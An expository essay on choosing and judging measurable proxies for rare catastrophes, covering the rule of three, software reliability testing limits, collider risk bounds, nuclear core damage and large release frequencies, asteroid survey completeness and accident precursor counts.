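# Measurable proxies for rare catastrophic risks: how to choose them and how to judge them

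## Why the probability of a rare catastrophe cannot be observed

A proxy for a catastrophic risk is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the probability of the catastrophe. Engineers, doctors, regulators and forecasters use proxies when an event is so rare, or so far in the future, that they can't estimate its frequency from past cases. Reactor meltdowns, flight computer failures, pandemics that start in a laboratory, nuclear war and human extinction all pose this problem, to varying degrees. The choice of proxy matters because people will work to improve the quantity they can measure, which may or may not reduce the risk.

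The *target* is the quantity one wants to know but cannot observe, here the probability of a given catastrophe over a given period. A driver, for example, may want to know the chance that her car will skid off a wet road in the coming year. She cannot observe that chance, and waiting to see whether she skids would be dangerous and teach her little, so she measures the depth of her tyre tread as a proxy. The chance of a skid also depends on speed, rain and brakes, but tread depth is related to it and she can measure it today. Researchers can check tread depth against thousands of real crashes. Nobody can make that kind of check for a rare catastrophe, largely for arithmetical reasons.

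### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no influence on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would make such a clean run rarer than one time in twenty. The largest value that escapes rejection solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the "rule of three" because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. Medical researchers often use it, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above thirty when a trial has found no case of a suspected harm. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1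 in 500.

The same rule gives the number of trials needed to support a safety claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3, so it takes about 460,000. If one failure occurs, the 95% requirement rises to roughly 474,000 trials. The trials must also resemble real use, which is often harder to achieve.

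Safety-critical software shows how quickly this gets out of hand. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The figure sounds extravagant, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. In the same year two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. They assumed a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and asked how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure:

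| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Budgets rarely cover more than ten copies of such a system. These numbers are also optimistic, because one failure is far too few for a reliable statistical estimate.

Programmers fix each bug as it appears, so the failure rate falls, and a "reliability growth model" extends the falling curve. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If the curve kept its shape, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the bugs that matter at this level almost never cause a failure.

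Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If an observer starts with no useful opinion and watches a program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. To have even odds that the program will survive the next billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. An observer can claim more only by starting with strong prior beliefs, and then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. Even if the developers' method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far below the assurance an aircraft needs.

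Cheaper computing has loosened the limit somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that engineers could now simulate enormous amounts of testing. But the results may be wrong if there are errors in the simulator or in the program that decides which outputs count as correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. That limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can gather about it.

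A planet is a much worse test specimen than a flight computer, because there is only one copy. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". What the planet does offer is a long run of years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the logic of the clean run to our species, which has survived for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. (The rule of three, applied to the same record, gives 1 in 67,000.)

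That is useful, but it covers only the hazards that our ancestors also faced. For nuclear war, the record is about eighty years without an event, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of just under 4% a year. That bound is consistent with a risk close to zero and with a war about once a generation. The calculation also treats each year since 1945 as a repeat of the same experiment, although arsenals, warning systems and governments have all changed. For weapons that nobody has built yet, there is no record from which to calculate a bound.

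People still publish probabilities for rare catastrophes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion. Estimates based on data and a model can also disagree. Two analyses of the chance that influenza research would set off a pandemic used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

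### Bounds and estimates

The rule of three produces a *bound*, a value that the target does not exceed according to some argument, rather than an estimate. The drug trial above gives no reason to expect liver failure in one patient out of 500, because the true rate may be anywhere below that, including zero. People confuse bounds with estimates in ordinary practice. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators want companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

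In the best-documented case, physicists made the opposite mistake and treated an upper bound as if it were reassurance. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists (Busza et al. and Dar et al.) gave theoretical reasons for thinking this impossible, and added an argument from observation. Cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and the stars are not turning into strange matter. Dar et al. used the rate at which stars explode to derive a probability of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Busza et al. used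 the survival of the Moon, and the bounds in their revised paper ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined what the two groups had said about these numbers. Dar and colleagues had written that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the true risk was at the bound, 2 in 100 million per ten-year run, the expected number of catastrophes over those 50 million runs would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Busza and colleagues had at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

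Kent proposed that anyone who has only an upper bound on a risk should ask whether they would proceed if the true risk equalled that bound. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Moon amounts to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the risk by the number of people is standard practice in risk analysis, although the head of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd". Kent's rule seems right for the case he had in mind, in which the bound is the only argument for safety, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous. Kent wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, and that a bound and theoretical reasons might together form a good case, provided that the two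 do not rest on the same assumptions.

In 2015 Kent added a note on the lunar bounds, which assume that cosmic rays would have produced one dangerous strangelet, on average, over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would then still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, the usual 95% standard requires three expected events, which would make the bounds about three times weaker.

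### When the argument may be wrong

Any calculated bound also rests on reasoning, and the reasoning can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). The reader wants P(X).

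Suppose the reported probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is still only one in a thousand. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

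A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has around thirty steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of the isotope lithium-7.

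P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it, and they use one in a thousand only as an illustration. When an argument for safety fails, we return to whatever we believed before hearing it, and for a far-fetched danger that may already have been a very small probability. Their extreme example is the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. No known mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil looks just as risky, and the two risks cancel out. The formula therefore does not turn every tiny probability into one in a million, but it does shift the dispute from the calculated figure to the probability that the argument fails and the probability of catastrophe if it does, which safety reports seldom discuss.

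An error in an argument can make a risk look too high or too low, but a reported figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower, so doubt about the argument pushes the total up. The remedy is a further argument that does not share the weaknesses of the existing one. The 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN gave three arguments against the fear that the collider would create dangerous black holes, and all three would have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first was that such black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do for the collider's black holes to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. The third was that if both claims were wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already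 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### Nobody left to keep the record

If an extinction-level event had struck the Earth in the past, nobody would be here to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such events happen. For example, suppose each period has a one in two chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives one eruption in ten. A period then passes without an eruption with probability 0.5 and brings an eruption that life survives with probability 0.05. On a planet where life still exists, eruptions will show up in about 0.05/0.55 of the periods, or one in eleven, which is 5.5 times lower than the true chance.

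Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will see. Real survivors are in the reverse position, since they know the frequency and want the chance. Suppose the record covers n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal. If p is the chance of an eruption and q the chance that life survives one, the probability of this record is proportional to

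p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k.

The factor q^k does not contain p, so it shrinks the probability of the record by the same proportion for every value of p and does not affect which value fits best. The rest is the ordinary formula for a coin that has come up heads k times in n throws, and the best estimate of p is k/n, the observed frequency. Life would hardly ever survive for long on a planet with frequent and mostly fatal eruptions, so long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence offsets the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

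Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and whose own existence never depended on it. The Martian can treat the geological record like a series of coin tosses. An Earthling with the same facts has no further evidence about volcanoes, so the two should agree. Anyone who rejects this must hold that being the Earthling rather than the Martian is itself evidence about eruptions. Thomas concedes that the result depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers dispute.

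For the natural extinction rate, the dispute over observer selection seems to matter much less than the shortage of trials. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the selection effect and found that their bounds on the rate weaken by less than a factor of two if the ability to study the past arises by a single chance event, however slow that event is. The record would fail to constrain the rate only if intelligent observers needed a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers consider implausible.

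### What people want a proxy for

How good a proxy must be depends on what it is used for. The legal minimum for tyre tread in much of Europe, 1.6 millimetres, works well enough as a signal to buy new tyres, although no driver could calculate her own chance of a skid from it. Proxies have five common uses.

- To estimate the target, one needs a numerical rule that leads from the proxy to a probability, and enough real cases to check the rule. Rare catastrophes almost never provide them.
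- To bound the target, one needs an argument that the true value lies no higher, and some idea of how likely the argument is to be wrong. The bound may sit far above the truth and still be useful.
- To rank actions, one can do without a probability altogether. It is enough that whichever action does more for the proxy also does more for the target.
- To follow a trend, one needs a link between proxy and target that stays the same over the years. If staff become more diligent about reporting incidents, the count goes up while the danger stays where it was.
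- To raise an alarm, one needs a proxy that crosses its threshold before the catastrophe, early enough for people to act, and without so many false alarms that they stop listening.

Whatever the use, four questions help in choosing a proxy or judging one.

1. Does the proxy vary with the target, so that a worse reading really does go with greater danger?
2. Does improvement carry over, so that an action which improves the proxy also improves the target, as doctors have to ask of every surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that they use in place of the outcome that matters to the patient?
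3. Does the link survive pressure, given Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the target once people aim at the measure?
4. Can the proxy show its users to be wrong, in the sense that some possible reading would make them conclude that the risk is higher than they had thought?

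## Measuring the steps that lead to a catastrophe

Reactor cores almost never melt, but power lines fail every year and operators routinely test their backup generators. Engineers can therefore break a catastrophe into steps that happen often enough to count, measure each step, and multiply. If A, B and C are three steps that must all occur, then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If a step never occurs in 300 trials, the rule of three puts its probability below 1 in 100. If a catastrophe requires three such steps, its probability is below one in a million. This takes 900 trials, where testing for the catastrophe directly would take three million, though with some loss of confidence. The result also depends on the list of steps being complete and the links between them being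 right, and more trials of the separate steps do not test either assumption.

### A small event tree

An event tree is a diagram that starts with a disturbance and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. For example, a hypothetical reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core, even after shutdown, because the fuel keeps giving off heat. The reactor loses grid power once every 20 years on average. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore grid power, and they fail to do so one time in ten.

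| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First generator works | 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.049 |
| First fails, second works | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.00098 |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| Both fail, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

Only the last path damages the core, about once in 500,000 years. A full assessment repeats this for many disturbances, such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes, and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. Nobody has observed this total directly, so analysts use a model to estimate it from events they have observed, such as grid failures and generator tests.

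### One cause, several failures

The last row of the table multiplies 0.02 by 0.02, which is correct only if the second generator is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. But the two generators may come from the same factory, burn fuel from the same delivery and depend on the same mechanic. Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when a single cause disables several safeguards at once.

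A simple way to include it is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that one generator fails, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause disables the other generator too. Then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, this is 0.002 + 0.000324, or about 0.0023, compared with 0.0004 from simple multiplication. Core damage now occurs once in 86,000 years, nearly six times as often as before, although the reliability of each generator is unchanged.

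The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth buying. If failures were independent, adding a third generator would reduce core damage from once in 500,000 years to once in 25 million. If the shared cause also disables the third generator, adding it only reduces core damage from once in 86,000 years to once in 100,000. Moving one generator to higher ground, or buying it from another maker, might reduce the risk far more.

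Some causes disable more than the generators. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the grid, disables both generators and blocks the roads that repair crews need. This flood would contribute more than eight times as much to the risk of core damage as the rest of the tree. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut the grid supply and the tsunami that followed flooded generators and switchgear. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

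Regulators knew about the problem long before that. The US design criteria for water-cooled reactors, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, call for designers to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". But β is hard to estimate for causes that have not yet occurred.

### The nuclear health objectives and their two proxies

American nuclear regulators at first made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and checked whether the plant could handle them, without calculating the accidents' probabilities. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dates the first method for quantifying the safety of water-cooled reactors to 1975. Interest in a numerical safety goal grew after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

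In 1980 the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a trial set of goals. One was that large-scale melting of fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A separate goal limited the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release of radioactive material. The committee did not propose a much lower limit on melting because it thought nobody could demonstrate one with high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures.

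The Commission adopted its final policy in 1986. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, a paper by the NRC's senior staff official, sets out its two health objectives:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
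- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The NRC put the background risk of accidental death at 5 in 10,000 a year, which allows a reactor to add 5 in 10 million. It put the background risk of fatal cancer at 2 in 1,000 a year, which allows a reactor to add 2 in a million. No health survey could detect increases that small. Analysts can calculate them, but the work is laborious because they have to model how radioactive material would escape the building, how the weather would spread it, and whether people would leave in time to avoid exposure.

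The NRC therefore uses two proxies that measure earlier steps in the chain. *Core damage frequency* is how often an accident severely damages the fuel in the reactor, with a benchmark of once in 10,000 reactor-years. *Large early release frequency* is how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, with a benchmark of once in 100,000 reactor-years.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for an advocacy group called the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, reproduces the NRC staff's derivation of both benchmarks. For a person living near the plant,

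yearly risk of death = sum over all releases of (frequency of the release × chance that it kills that person).

The staff replaced the sum with a single term by assuming that one very severe kind of release accounts for all the risk. They took the chance of death from a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia. For an early release it was 0.03, so the highest frequency compatible with the first health objective is

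0.0000005 / 0.03 ≈ 0.000017 per year,

which the staff rounded down to 1 in 100,000. For later deaths from cancer the figure was 0.004, which gives

0.000002 / 0.004 = 0.0005 per year,

and the staff rounded this down to 1 in 10,000. The second calculation also assumes that the containment, the thick building around the reactor, fails every time the core is damaged.

Each benchmark effectively sets an upper bound on risk. If the Surry numbers apply, a plant that meets both benchmarks also meets the health objectives, usually by a wide margin, but a plant that misses one may still meet them. Surry's calculated risk of early death is about 1.6 in 100 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of the objective. The release behind the 0.03 accounted for only 8% of that risk. Another release in the study had a slightly higher fatality chance, 0.034, but the rounding more than covers the difference.

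The derivation justifies 1 in 10,000 but doesn't explain where the number came from. The advisory committee was using it in 1980, before the Surry study existed, and the Commission approved it as a benchmark in 1990. A round number can turn out to be cautious enough, so its origin matters less than the derivation's reliance on fatality chances from one plant of moderate size. Many American reactors are considerably more powerful, while some of the small designs now seeking licences would hold less than a hundredth as much radioactive material.

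The health objectives can also change for reasons unrelated to reactors. White notes that accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 in 10,000 people in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the first objective would therefore allow a more dangerous reactor. Cancer deaths fell over a longer period, which would tighten the second objective.

### What the two frequencies leave out

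Core damage frequency doesn't measure anything that happens after the core is damaged, so a stronger containment would save lives without changing it. Callan considered whether the Commission should make the 1 in 10,000 benchmark a fundamental goal, and warned that on its own it could be taken to imply little need for such protection. The staff calculation had, after all, allowed for a containment that always fails. Large early release frequency covers much of what core damage frequency leaves out, which is a good reason to use the two together.

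Neither proxy covers lost land. The 1980 advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland or a major aquifer but proposed no goal for it. Callan raised the issue again in 1997, citing the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The omission is hard to defend after Fukushima. Nobody there died of acute radiation exposure, so the accident would count for very little under the first health objective, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, many for years.

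The health objectives also concern the risk to an individual. A reactor beside a city and one in a desert could impose the same risk on each neighbour, although an accident near the city would kill many more people. Callan also pointed out that a yearly average can hide short periods of much greater danger, such as when workers have partly drained the cooling system for maintenance.

Core damage frequency leaves out the pools of water where operators keep used fuel, which stays hot for years after it leaves the reactor. It also covers only one reactor, while many sites have several. If a site has six reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, one core would melt about every 1,700 years if the reactors fail independently, but all six would melt at once about every 10,000 years if they always fail together. Each reactor has the same core damage frequency in both cases,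 but six simultaneous meltdowns could overwhelm emergency services.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveys how regulators around the world handle spent fuel and simultaneous failures, both of which are still open problems. Switzerland has a benchmark for fuel damage that covers the storage pools as well as the core. Britain calculates the risk for a whole site and sets a target for accidents that would kill 100 people. Such measures are closer to what the public cares about, but they require the long calculation that the simpler proxies were meant to avoid.

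### Calculated frequencies and real accidents

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough check. Five reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including the partial fuel melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 would raise the rate to about one per 2,500.

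The three Fukushima meltdowns had the same cause, so they count statistically as one accident, which brings the total to three severe accidents. If the world fleet's accident rate were exactly the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more would be about 32%. Treating the five meltdowns as independent makes the record look much worse than the benchmark, because the probability of five or more accidents would be only about 5%. With only three accidents, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years.

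The benchmark is within that range. Calculated frequencies for individual plants are often lower, and they match the accident record less well. A calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 per year is ordinary for an American plant. If that were the true average across reactors, the chance of three or more accidents so far would be below 1%.

The comparison may make the calculations look less accurate than they are. Chernobyl had a design that no Western regulator would have licensed, Three Mile Island came before plants routinely made such assessments, and operators everywhere changed equipment and training after each accident. Another possibility is that the calculations left out what actually went wrong. The core damage estimates made for Fukushima before the accident dealt with failures that began inside the plant, so they did not cover a tsunami. In either case, the low figures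 apply only to a list of causes, and the accident record includes causes that were missing from the list.

The second reading deserves more weight than the industry usually gives it, because repairs made after an accident best address the causes it revealed. Still, three accidents are too few to settle the matter. They are enough to rule out a claim that the whole world fleet has always run at 1 in a million, but a regulator cannot use them to determine whether a particular modern plant is at 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000. Counts of less serious events, such as those in the NRC's precursor programme, provide more data.

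### The rules in 2026

For operating reactors in the United States, the two frequencies are objectives, not legal limits. Since 1998 the NRC has considered them, along with safety margins, layers of protection and monitoring, when judging changes that a plant's owner wants to make. Gordon and colleagues found that 1 in 100,000 is a common benchmark for core damage elsewhere, especially for new plants. The Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in a million, while the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number.

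The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and gives new American plants an alternative to the older licensing rules. NRC staff had wanted to make the health objectives a requirement in Part 53, but the commissioners rejected that in 2024. Applicants must instead propose "comprehensive risk metrics" and matching objectives that the agency finds acceptable.

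In its replies to public comments, the NRC said that applicants may still use the health objectives, or core damage and large early release frequencies, but that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for some designs. In a molten salt reactor, for instance, the fuel can be liquid from the start. One commenter objected that the requirement is subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The objection has some force, because reactors are harder to compare when each applicant suggests its own measure, and applicants have an incentive to suggest one that favors their design. But this approach also avoids forcing a bad proxy on an unfamiliar design.

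On 20 August 2026, the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments until 21 September. It is also revising its older rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a proposal of 16 July that would let owners use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant would increase the frequency of accidents no more than minimally. The agency estimated that it would publish the final version in December 2026. If it adopts that change, more decisions will rest on small differences between calculated accident frequencies, and there have been far too few accidents to check those differences.

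### Asteroid surveys

For asteroids, the step that people measure is much closer to the catastrophe. An asteroid a kilometre or more across could do damage worldwide. One hits the Earth about every 500,000 years on average, so the background risk is about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers can find the asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's and calculate where each will be over the next hundred years.

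The proxy is *survey completeness*, the share of near-Earth asteroids above a given size that astronomers have found. For those over a kilometre it is about 95%, and none of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the missing 5% are as dangerous, one for one, as the rest, then

remaining risk = background risk × (1 − completeness) = 1/5,000 × 0.05 = 1 in 100,000 per century.

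Surveys have done less well with smaller asteroids. An asteroid at least 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, hits Earth roughly every 20,000 years, a risk of 1 in 200 per century. By 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the asteroids this size, leaving a risk of about 1 in 360 per century from the rest. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% by 2020. If NASA had met that deadline, the remaining risk would have been 1 in 2,000.

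Progress on this proxy is close to progress on the target because the two are linked by simple arithmetic and well-tested physics. Each additional percentage point of completeness removes the same amount of background risk, provided that the newly found asteroids turn out to be harmless. The calculation doesn't require estimates of human error or equipment failure, and cataloguing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit.

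An asteroid survey improves people's knowledge of the hazard without changing the hazard itself, and its findings can raise the estimated risk. In February 2025 the calculated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4, roughly 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, before further observations brought it down almost to zero. If a survey discovered a large asteroid on a collision course, completeness and the estimated risk would both rise. That discovery would be the survey's most valuable result, because decades of warning might allow people to deflect the asteroid. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid that circles a larger one and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

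Completeness has to be estimated, because nobody has a list of the asteroids still missing. Astronomers can check the estimate by measuring how many of the asteroids a survey detects are already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids it detects are already there, about 5% of large asteroids remain to be found. The method works less well for asteroids that spend most of their time near the Sun in the sky, where every telescope has trouble seeing them. If the missing asteroids were on average twice as likely to hit the Earth as the known ones, the remaining risk from large asteroids would be 1 in 50,000 per century instead of 1 in 100,000.

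The count excludes comets from the outer solar system, which may give only months of warning. Comets make up a small part of the background risk, but their share of the remaining risk grows as surveys find more asteroids. If comets accounted for 2% of the original 1 in 5,000 risk, they would now pose two-fifths as much risk as all the large asteroids not yet found.

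## Counting near misses

A regulator can learn little about any one plant from three severe reactor accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, but smaller incidents happen often. Some of them complete part of the path to core damage. For example, the grid fails and one emergency generator does not start, but the other does. Engineers call such an incident a *precursor*, or near miss. Precursors are far more common than accidents, and they sometimes reveal a path that nobody had put in the event tree.

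American regulators have analysed precursors systematically since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to a committee that reviewed the first reactor risk study and recommended in 1978 that analysts make more use of operating experience. The accident at Three Mile Island then showed the danger of ignoring a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to send customers clearer instructions, but it did not do so in time. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor came from the same company. The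 operators made the same mistake, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

### From an incident to a number

Owners of American nuclear plants must report any event that departs from the terms of their licence or disables a safety function. Reviewers discard about 85% of these reports as minor. Analysts enter each remaining incident into a computer model of the plant, which is essentially a very large event tree. They set the failure probability of whatever failed to 1 and leave every other safeguard at its usual failure rate, even if it worked during the incident. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an incident like this one would end in core damage.

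Suppose the hypothetical reactor from the event tree loses grid power while mechanics are overhauling the first of its two generators. Both of those things have happened, so each counts as 1, while the second generator and the staff keep their usual failure rates of 0.02 and 0.1:

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

A real incident received the same score. In February 1996 the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost its grid connection when a transformer shorted out during a storm, and one of its emergency generators could not supply power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the event at 2 in 1,000. (The match is a coincidence, since the real model has many more branches.)

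The score depends on why the first generator was unavailable. If it was being overhauled, there is no reason to doubt the second one. If it broke down, the second may have the same defect. When a tenth of failures come from shared causes, the second generator's chance of failing rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, and the incident scores 0.012, six times the score for an overhaul.

Often there is no disturbance at all, and a routine test simply finds a broken generator. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. With one generator out of action, core damage frequency at the hypothetical plant rises from 0.000002 to 0.0001 per year. In 2024 a generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of action for 96 days. A fault of that length at the hypothetical plant would add

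(0.0001 − 0.000002) × 96/365 ≈ 0.000026.

The NRC put the actual increase at Susquehanna between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Real plants usually have more ways to cool the core than the hypothetical one.

An incident or fault that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 a "significant" one. If the reactor shut down during the incident, the threshold may be higher than 1 in a million, because analysts compare the score with the plant's calculated risk from losing its normal cooling. As a result, an event at one plant can be excluded even though it scores higher than an event that counts at another. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count. Four months later a loss of grid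 power at South Texas 1 scored 4 in a million and did count.

### Davis-Besse and the recent counts

The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list also happened at Davis-Besse. In early 2002 workers were repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency pumps, but debris might have clogged the sump from which they recirculate water, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down. Together these faults scored 6 in 1,000.

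The NRC's inspection ratings usually assess one lapse at a time, so an analysis that combines overlapping faults adds important information here. But the hole had probably been growing for years, and it was not counted until somebody saw it. A low precursor count can mean that a plant has few faults or that its staff have found few of them.

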